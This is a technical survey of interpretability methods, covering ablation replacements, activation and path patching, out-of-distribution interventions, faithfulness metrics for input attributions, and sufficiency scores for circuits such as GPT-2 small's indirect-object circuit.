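In a pilot study of how often papers overstate their findings, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of the method behind it. The wording was at a higher level in 53.5% of cases, typically because a paper used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe the result of a patching experiment. This evidence is limited, because Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations and a check against the original papers covered only 12 of the 50. When seven language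 models classified the claims independently, they agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scheme also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers just mean "is decodable from". Not counting the most conventional phrases as overstatements lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues present the figure as a measure of how readers could misread the claims, not as evidence against the findings.

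Claims of necessity must also specify what replaces the removed component. Otherwise, a claim such as "without this head, the model would have answered differently" has no definite meaning.

### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a component outputs 11 on inputs of kind P and 9 on inputs of kind Q, the two kinds are equally common, and the score is the component's output minus 8. The score is then 3 on P and 1 on Q. The effect of "removing" the component depends on the replacement:

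| Replacement | Value used | Change in score on P | Change in score on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −11 | −9 |
| Mean ablation | 10 | −1 | +1 |
| Swap from the other kind | 9 on P, 11 on Q | −2 | +2 |
| Resample ablation (value from a random input) | 9 or 11, equally often | −1 on average | +1 on average |

On P, the same component is worth 11, 1 or 2, and none of these numbers is a mistake. They answer different questions.

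Zero ablation measures the component's contribution relative to an output of zero. Of the 11 points it removes on P, 10 are the component's average contribution across all inputs, and only 1 is specific to P. The full 11 is the right number if we care about the constant part. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and if later layers have only received values near 10, a zero may disrupt them in ways unrelated to P or Q.

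Mean ablation leaves the constant part in place and measures how much this input's difference from the average input matters. Resampling measures nearly the same thing but uses only values that the component really produces. With either method, the changes on P and Q cancel if we average them with their signs, and the component appears to do nothing. Measuring the distance from the original output avoids this, because distances are never negative.

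The swap from Q measures how much the difference between P and Q matters. Heimersheim and Nanda like swaps because the experimenter can choose that difference. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying in values from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it handles the language. Zeroing a component would have an effect if the component helped handle the landmark, the language, or anything else about the sentence. However, a swap can't detect the role of anything the two prompts share, so the Louvre test would miss a component that only makes the model expect a place name.

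Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from a different question: how well could the model have done without this component? They point out that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It *deletes* information about the input, which is the effect we want to measure. It can also *spoof*, meaning that it inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage. In the notation used earlier, it picks the value

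*a*\* = the *a* that minimises the average of *L*( *f*(*x*; *A* ← *a*), *f*(*x*) ),

where *L* measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones.

In the table's example the best constant is 10, the same as the mean, at least if we measure damage by squared error. The best constant can differ from the mean when later layers respond nonlinearly. Suppose the component also outputs 4 on text that is neither P nor Q, and the model then relies on other evidence. Let the damage be 0 for the correct value, 2 for the value belonging to the other kind, 5 for a 10 (which never occurs naturally) and 0.5 for a 4. Mean ablation then does 5 damage, resampling does 1 on average because it picks the wrong kind half the time, and the constant 4 does 0.5. If no other constant does better, 0.5 is the optimal-ablation score, and the extra damage from the other methods is spoofing.

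No replacement that ignores the input can do less average damage than the best constant. A random replacement uses different constants on different occasions, so its average damage is an average of the damage those constants do, which can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. This limit doesn't apply to a swap matched to the prompt. The "Alice" prompt shares every other word with the original, so the head's output on it may still carry a good deal of information about the original.

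Li and Janson compared the methods on the repeated-name task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the optimal-ablation effect was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7% of the resampling effect. They conclude that spoofing makes up most of what the older methods measure. Optimal ablation was expected to give a lower number because it searches for the lowest, but the gap didn't have to be this wide. The comparison with matched swaps, which replaced the names with random other names, is better evidence. Optimal ablation ranked components in nearly the same order as those swaps (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation), and its median effect was 88.9% of theirs. A well-chosen swap therefore gives much the same answer here without any fitting, and optimal ablation helps most on tasks where nobody can think of a good matching prompt.

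The choice can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. Researchers had looked for where GPT-2-XL recalls facts like the Eiffel Tower's city by adding random noise to the subject's name and then restoring parts of the network. Li and Janson replaced the name with a fitted constant instead. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The constant therefore gives a more sharply localised result, but nobody knows the true locations, so the experiment can't show that this result is more accurate.

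In practice, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, find the constant by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it gradually for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if performance on held-out examples no longer improves. They minimise the model's prediction error on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the distance from the original model's predictions. If the original model is sometimes wrong, the two methods can produce different constants. Either constant can also reproduce an effect that the component has equally on all the task's prompts, so a head that always pushes the model towards answering with some name would score near zero.

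### Which run to change

A swap uses two prompts, a *clean* one that produces the behaviour and an altered one, called *corrupted*. We can swap values in either direction. In denoising, we restore a clean value in the corrupted run and see whether the behaviour comes back. In noising, we put a corrupted value into the clean run and see whether the behaviour breaks.

A convenient score for restoring is the share of the lost behaviour that returns, (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted). If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, the share is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Asiaee limits this score to between 0 and 1, which suits the statistics but hides when a patch overshoots or makes the behaviour worse.

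Restoring a component can have no effect even when corrupting it does, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a small circuit in which A and B feed C, and C drives the behaviour. A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. Suppose C needs both A and B (AND). Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still off, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them (OR), restoring A alone is enough, while corrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still switches C on.

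A null result therefore doesn't establish that A is irrelevant. Restoring A may have no effect because A works only together with another component, B, and corrupting A may have no effect because B can replace it. Real networks contain backup heads that take over when the usual one is ablated. Changing A and B together resolves the ambiguity, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and an effect may depend on more than two heads.

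A positive result from restoring is also easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. When they are all corrupted and just one is restored, the behaviour returns only if that one is the neuron. The neuron still depends on the other parts, because its clean value already contains the results of the clean computation before it. Restoring finds a place that all the needed information passes through, while corrupting finds the parts that the behaviour needs.

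One approach is to change one component at a time while exploring, using prompts that differ narrowly. Confirming a finished hypothesis then involves varying everything it mentions and corrupting all the components outside the proposed circuit at once. Exploring a large model this way is slow, but *attribution patching* is faster. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, it estimates the effect of every swap from the slope of the output, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimate is linear, so it can suggest which components to test but can't replace the test.

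### Following one path

Changing a component normally changes everything downstream that depends on it. The resulting change in output is the component's *total effect*. Part of this effect may be *direct*, and part may be *indirect*, meaning it passes through another component, which statisticians call a mediator.

Suppose B copies the value of A, and the output is A + 2B. Raising A from 1 to 3 raises the output from 3 to 9, a total effect of 6. If we raise A but hold B at 1, the output rises only to 5, so the direct effect is 2. If we leave A at 1 but set B to 3, the value it would have had if we had raised A, the output rises to 7, so the indirect effect through B is 4. In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

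Direct and indirect effects needn't add up to the total effect. If the output is A × B and both values rise from 1 to 3, the total effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the direct and indirect effects are 2 each. The other 4 points appear only when A and B change together, as in an AND circuit. Starting with both values at 3 and lowering one at a time gives an effect of 6 for each, which adds up to more than the total of 8. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that patching results contain such interactions, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched values.

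In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this way of splitting effects to language models to study gender bias. Suppose a prompt mentions a nurse, and replacing "nurse" with "man" makes "he" more likely as a later word. To find an attention head's indirect effect, one keeps "nurse" in the prompt but replaces the head's output with the output it produces for "man". Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, and that some components amplified or suppressed others.

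*Path patching* goes further and changes what one chosen component receives from another. Wang and colleagues did it in four runs:

1. Run the original prompt and save every value.
2. Run the altered prompt and save the output of the sending head.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's altered output, holding every other attention head at its original value. Save what the receiving component would compute.
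4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to that saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Path patching can distinguish arrangements that ordinary patching can't. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component A affects the output either entirely through another component, B, or directly, while B reads from A and boosts or damps the signal. Corrupting A has the same kind of effect in both cases, but only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

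A claim about a path should list what the experimenter held fixed, because that determines which paths count as direct. In the third run, Wang and colleagues held the attention heads fixed but let the MLP blocks recompute, so a path they counted as direct could pass through an MLP. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths, so a researcher can state a whole wiring diagram as one claim about which paths matter.

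### States that the network never reaches

All these tests put the network into a state it didn't reach by itself. The main objection is that this state may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything that occurred in training. The output we measure still shows what the network does in that state, but it may not reveal anything about how the network normally works.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or means takes the model too far from activations that could really occur. This is a reason to copy values from real inputs instead. Copying helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two numbers in an activation are only ever (1, 1) or (5, 5). Copying just the first number from a (5, 5) run into a (1, 1) run gives (5, 1), a pair the model never produces, even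 though both numbers came from real inputs.

Whether this matters depends on the later layers. If they use only the first number, the strange pair is harmless. But suppose one neuron responds when the first number exceeds the second by more than 3, which never happens on normal text but does happen after the swap. If that neuron changes the answer, the swap will seem to confirm that the first number controls the answer, even though the change came through a route that the model never uses on normal text. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) call the first case harmless and the second pernicious. They found that a wide range of intervention methods often push activations away from their natural distribution. This alone doesn't show how often the shift is pernicious, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* records a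 dispute about how common dormant routes are in practice.

*reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting models that score other models' answers, can flag suspicious patches automatically. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, in units of the normal spread and allowing for correlations, and by default flags anything beyond 2. That threshold is sensible for a single number, since about 95% of values in a bell curve lie within 2 units of the mean, but typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. In a bell-shaped cloud with 768 dimensions, the size of an activation in GPT-2 small, an ordinary point lies about 28 units from the centre (the square root of 768), so the default would flag nearly everything. It would be better to compare each patch's distance with those of fresh natural activations. The library also labels a flagged patch pernicious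 if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. We would also expect a large effect from a genuine cause, so the label is a reason to check the patch again but doesn't establish that anything is wrong with it.

Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that disturbs the model least. This reduces the damage from inconsistent signals, but Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain, because every available value may carry some information. Low damage also does not prove that the resulting state is natural. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a method by Luo and colleagues that learns what natural activations look like and moves an altered activation back among them. But this can undo the experiment. For example, moving (5, 1) to the nearest natural pair gives (5, 5) or (1, 1), and neither is the change the claim was about.

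A more thorough reply is to train the model on the altered states, so that they no longer fall outside its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this for missing words. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B to fill in random words that had been replaced with a marker for "missing". The share of missing words varied from none to all. The developers argue that an input with a word removed therefore resembles the training data. This is plausible, although random removal will seldom produce the exact pattern a tester chooses, such as a text missing all its most important words.

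The argument covers missing input words but doesn't carry over to switched-off heads or neurons. Madsen and colleagues handle one internal case by designing the model so that its last step adds up contributions from named concepts. Deleting a concept then changes the scores by exactly its contribution, because no later layers follow. To prepare a network for ablation of ordinary components, developers would have to switch components off at random during training. The network would probably learn to compensate for the missing parts, so corrupting any one of them would have less effect. The method also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained in the usual way.

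## Grading claims about which parts of the input mattered

Claims about the input are the easiest to test, because the tester can edit the text or image without having to edit the network's activations directly. Suppose a classifier gives this film review a 0.90 probability of being positive: "A wonderful film. The plot drags and most jokes fall flat, but the superb cast saves it." We want to know which words were responsible.

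A claim about which parts of the input mattered may come as *attribution scores*, which are numbers for each word's estimated importance, or as a *rationale*, a selected set of words without numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the usual ways to compute scores. Some methods delete or mask a word and measure the change in output. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. LIME blanks out many random sets of words and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from the words that remain. Shapley methods average the effect of adding a word over many combinations of the others. Selecting the highest-scoring words turns any set of scores into a rationale.

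Neither form expresses every way the input can matter. In one of Sun's examples, a fact-checking model relies on the name "Rodney" appearing in both a claim and the evidence for it. Separate scores for the two occurrences don't show that the model relies on the match.

### Keeping the words and deleting them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two tests for rationales. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer on input *x*. Then

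- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(rationale only)
- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(rationale deleted)

On these measures, a good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning the chosen words alone nearly reproduce the answer, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model's confidence drops without them. Circuit researchers also test whether chosen components can nearly reproduce the answer alone.

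Suppose rationale A for our review is "wonderful film" and rationale B is "superb cast", and the classifier behaves like this:

| | Rationale only | Rationale deleted | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A does better on sufficiency and B does better on comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. "Wonderful film" is strong praise and is almost enough by itself. But if we delete it, "superb cast" still makes up for the bad plot and jokes. If we delete "superb cast" instead, nothing offsets those complaints, and the probability falls below one half.

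DeYoung and colleagues intended comprehensiveness to show whether a rationale includes everything the model needed, but it measures something closer to necessity. A rationale can have high comprehensiveness and still leave out a great deal. B, for example, scores 0.50 although it omits "wonderful film", which can produce a probability of 0.85 on its own.

Longer rationales also tend to do better on both tests, so a fair comparison keeps the length fixed. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each score over rationales made of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and they did the same for random rankings as a baseline. Here are their results for a classifier of film reviews:

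| Source of the scores | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with the annotators barely more than random scores did, but it did best on both erasure tests. Attention agreed with them most but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods other than random scoring. On another dataset, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the attention rationales had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words. LIME has an advantage on these tests because it also computes its scores by erasing words.

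### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Erasure tests of this kind use only the ranking of the words and ignore the size of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the numbers themselves. They treat attribution scores as predictions of how much the output will change when someone alters the input. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of those predictions:

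infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

Suppose a different review contains two words of praise, "brilliant" and "moving". Deleting "brilliant" lowers the probability by 0.20, deleting "moving" lowers it by 0.10, and deleting both lowers it by 0.50, because each word partly makes up for the loss of the other. If we only delete one word at a time, an explanation that scores the words 0.20 and 0.10 has an infidelity of zero, and one that scores them 0.30 and 0.10 has an infidelity of 0.005.

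If the test also includes the double deletion, and all three deletions are equally likely, the scores 0.20 and 0.10 have an infidelity of 0.013, because they predict a drop of 0.30 where the real drop is 0.50. The rival predicts a drop of 0.40, and its infidelity is 0.007. So the better explanation depends on which deletions we try. Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing methods produce the scores with the lowest infidelity for some choice of changes, so we should expect a method to do well when the tester makes the same choice.

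### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain these reversals by splitting every metric into three parts: the *comparisons*, which are the altered inputs the model is run on; the *assessment rule*, which determines what counts as a good result on each comparison; and the *aggregation*, which combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form.

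Sufficiency makes a single comparison using only the rationale, and a high probability is better. Comprehensiveness deletes the rationale, so a low probability is better. Infidelity averages the squared errors between predicted and observed changes over many alterations. Faithfulness correlation, a related metric, measures the correlation between those changes instead. If all of an explanation's scores were exactly ten times too large, its correlation would still be perfect, but its infidelity would be very high.

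They also prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each favour a different explanation of the same output. Their example is a model with four input features and a score of 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points respectively. An explanation that gives the features those numbers as weights has zero infidelity, but its top two features score only 1 point by themselves. An explanation that ranks features 2 and 3 highest does better on sufficiency, because that pair scores 7 by itself. One that ranks features 3 and 4 highest does best on comprehensiveness, because removing that pair lowers the score by 19. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

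Shanklin and colleagues argue that the three metrics measure different things, so more careful measurement would not necessarily make them agree. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but highlighting a phrase doesn't make clear what is being claimed about the model. It could mean that these words were enough to produce the answer, or that the answer depended on them. For our review, A is better on the first reading and B on the second.

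*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) combines the two scores into a "faithfulness gap", which is how much of the output survives with the rationale alone minus how much survives without it. The gap is 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, so B ranks higher. This ranking gives both questions equal weight, which would need a justification.

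### The reasons for refusing credit

The purpose of an explanation sometimes supplies such a reason. In the United States, a creditor who refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rule requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor considered or scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision.

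The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and switches the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's. Averaging the effect of each switch over all possible orders divides the full difference in score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so the bank's procedure includes a faithfulness metric, though nobody described it that way.

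The setting gives good reasons to choose one reference over another. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line. The notice should explain why the bank refused this applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an excellent customer. The official interpretation gives two examples of comparison groups, applicants at or slightly above the passing score and all applicants, so the rule permits a profile close to the approval line but doesn't require it.

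How to treat joint effects remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

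Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If both factors are bad and either one alone triggers the penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so the notice would omit both. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They conclude that anyone who uses the bank's ranking must explain why dividing responsibility matters more here than pointing applicants to the most useful correction.

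### Erased inputs and retraining

Deleting "superb cast" from our review leaves "but the saves it", which is ungrammatical. The fall to 0.40 might be due to the missing praise or to the broken sentence. Replacing values inside a network raises the same problem, but researchers encountered it early in their work with images.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, and the original classifier failed because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

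Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image. They replace the top 10%, say, with the average colour, train new classifiers from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy. They repeat this for larger percentages, with five training runs each. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. Plain gradients and two other popular methods did no better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

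One objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is not the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to one particular classifier. Suppose a classifier relies on "Spielberg" and ignores "wonderful". If we delete "Spielberg" everywhere and retrain, the new classifier can learn from "wonderful" and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor grade to an explanation that correctly identified "Spielberg" as important to the original classifier.

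An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present in favour of retraining seems to illustrate the objection. They created examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and fitted a linear model. Removing the other twelve quickly damaged the original model but did no harm after retraining. They take this to show that the test without retraining is misleading. However, all 16 features shared a common source of noise, so the original model could use the other twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it. If it did, it depended on those features, and the test without retraining correctly showed this.

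A good ROAR score isn't reliable evidence either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring uses no knowledge of the model, so it can't add information about what the model does. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. The cause seems to be the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after erasing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after erasing one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered missing pixels are easier to guess from their neighbours than a whole missing part, such as the bird's head. ROAR can therefore give a method a better score for highlighting compact regions, and a comparison with randomly scattered pixels won't reveal this.

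### Training with erased words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that when words are erased from a fixed model's input, the erasure must have caused any drop in confidence, because nothing else changed. They therefore think the usual complaint about erased inputs is slightly wrong. Their own objection is that the model's response to a text full of gaps depends on things it never learned from data, such as the random numbers its training started from, but people who read "this word was important" expect to find out what the model learned.

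They solve this by training the model on erased inputs from the start. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words and has the same correct answer. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on erased text. Unlike ROAR, this method lets a tester grade a single explanation of the model people will use.

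The new training also changed the scores a lot. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each input and kept the set with the best score. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, these sets had a sufficiency of −1.5 points with ordinary models, meaning the models were more confident with a few words than with the whole text. After the new training, sufficiency was 15.4 points. On a question-answering dataset, comprehensiveness fell from 56 to 32 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores had been too easy to find, because odd inputs can push an ordinary model's confidence close to 0 or 1. That probably explains much of the change, but the models with the new training may also really depend less on any one word.

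Without such training, the method of erasing matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on ordinary models. Replacing words with a "missing" marker, or preventing the network from attending to them, reduced accuracy least. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model, and averaging over the possibilities, often left accuracy more than 10 points lower. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes realistic replacements as the principled solution, though one that requires a second model, which also needs checking. This view is compatible with the results, because a replacement can lower accuracy without making the text look strange. For example, "the dull cast" looks normal but adds false evidence.

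The main advance since then has been to do such training at larger scale, as with Steerling-8B. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, also add a condition to the definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated error, which is close to setting a maximum infidelity score. The model's training must also have prepared it for those changes, which excludes most models in use today.

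### When the model already knows the answer

Common practice has changed less. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests explanations of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by replacing sentences of the prompt with the token that marks the end of a text, starting with the sentences ranked most important. After each replacement, the experimenters measure the probability of the original output, and a faster fall counts as greater faithfulness. Their method scored best in all 40 comparisons on two datasets. But a row of end markers in the middle of a prompt is unusual input for a language model, and nobody retrained the models to handle it. The results show that the method found sentences whose replacement has a large effect, but these may not be exactly the sentences the model relied on.

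Another problem, mostly absent with small classifiers, is that a large language model may be able to answer a question about a document without using the document. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* applies the two ERASER tests to generated biographies, checking whether the content of the original output remains when the model is given only the selected sentences or everything except them. Deleting the selected sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the models could write plausible text from memory.

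The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls erasure tests unreliable for these models. If an explanation attributes an answer to one sentence and the answer stays the same without it, the explanation may still be faithful, because the model could have used the sentence when it was there and its memory when it wasn't, as in an OR circuit. Erasure may also make the text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Replacing the sentence with newly written text may introduce patterns that the model responds to for other reasons, such as a preference for text it generated itself.

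A tester can check whether the model can answer from memory by asking the question without the document. If the model gives the same answer, then an unchanged answer after deleting one sentence is almost no evidence about whether the model used that sentence. It's better to run the deletion test on questions that the model gets wrong without the document and right with it.

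## Measuring whether a circuit is sufficient

The sufficiency test for rationales keeps a few words of the input and deletes the others. Researchers test a circuit in a similar way, by keeping only its components and ablating the rest of the network. If the network still produces the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient for it. Circuit papers usually call the resulting score "faithfulness", but a circuit can score highly while omitting components that the model relies on.

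The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a score *F*, usually the average logit difference.
2. Run the model on those prompts while ablating everything outside the circuit. This gives *F*(circuit).
3. Compare the result with *F*(model), the score of the intact model, and *F*(all ablated), the score after ablating the circuit as well.

The usual formula for the comparison is

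sufficiency = (*F*(circuit) − *F*(all ablated)) ÷ (*F*(model) − *F*(all ablated))

A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated network and 1 if its average matches the model's.

Suppose the intact model prefers "John" to "Mary" by 4 logits, and we ablate components by copying in values from prompts whose right answer is "Mary". Ablating everything then gives a logit difference of about −4. If we ablate everything except the circuit and the difference is 3, the circuit has recovered 7 of the 8 logits between the two extremes, so its sufficiency is 0.875. Dividing 3 by 4 would give 0.75. It would also give a sufficiency of 0 for a circuit with a logit difference of 0, even though that circuit had recovered half of the 8 logits.

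If the circuit gives 6, its sufficiency is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If it gives −5, its sufficiency is −0.125, because the parts we kept favour the wrong answer even more than the fully ablated network does. A circuit that scores 1.25 is as far from matching the model as one that scores 0.75. The formula also becomes unstable when ablating everything hardly changes *F*, because the denominator is then close to zero.

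In practice, scores can be far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which looks for circuits that handle temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. Including more features slowly moved the scores towards 1, with some reversals.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In the "Mary gave the apple to" prompts, the person who receives the apple is the indirect object. For *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues made these prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

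Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do most of the work, roughly by ruling out the repeated name and outputting the other. They found the heads by path patching, starting with those that affect the logits directly and working backwards. The heads fall into seven groups:

- *Duplicate-token heads* act at the second "Mary", look back to the first one and pass on its position.
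- *Previous-token heads* and *induction heads* together supply the same signal by another route.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, here Mary) bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer later heads away from "Mary".
- *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "John", and raise its logit.
- *Negative name-mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that these help the model hedge against confident mistakes.
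- *Backup name-mover heads* take over the copying if someone ablates the regular ones.

The researchers also tested whether the early heads (duplicate-token and induction) carry the repeated name or its position. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that altered the position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced it by less than 8% as much as patching those heads. So "detects the repeated name" would be a poor label for the early heads, whose outputs mostly encode where the name first appeared.

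To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over prompts containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave the apple to". They took a separate mean for each template, which preserves the grammar. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept the information that some name appears twice, which is part of what the circuit has to compute. The circuit also specifies token positions, so they also ablated its own heads at positions where it doesn't use them.

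The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of it. This ratio omits the *F*(all ablated) term, but that should hardly matter because the term should be close to zero. With all the heads ablated, no information about the names in the prompt reaches the last position, and since the names are random, neither should have an advantage on average.

More importantly, the researchers left the MLP blocks intact when they measured the 87%. They found that GPT-2 could usually do the task without any single MLP except the first, but not with all the later ones removed. The 87% therefore describes 26 heads working together with every MLP in the network. It also applies only to prompts like those in the templates. When the researchers inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well, the intact model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had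 predicted such failures from the circuit, but they acknowledge that on these prompts its heads behave in ways their account doesn't cover.

A high score also doesn't identify a unique circuit. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads, and its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The smaller circuit scores better on sufficiency alone, although it leaves out heads that affect the answer. The paper therefore also tests for completeness and minimality.

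Restoring clean values in a corrupted run is even less selective. When Asiaee did this with indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads, every circuit recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour. Restoring just three name-mover heads recovered 96.4%. But, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, the restored values already contain the results of earlier clean computation. The three heads couldn't do the task with the rest of the network ablated, so the 96.4% doesn't measure sufficiency in the sense used here.

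### Averages that hide the errors

The order in which we average and divide can change the score. Suppose we test a circuit on two prompts, with these logit differences:

| | Model | Circuit | All ablated | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.375 |

If we average the logit differences before dividing, the circuit scores 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.0, which looks perfect. If we divide first and then average, it scores 1.375. But the circuit misses the model's value by 1 logit on both prompts, so the mean absolute gap is 1. These errors cancel in the ratio of means because they have opposite signs.

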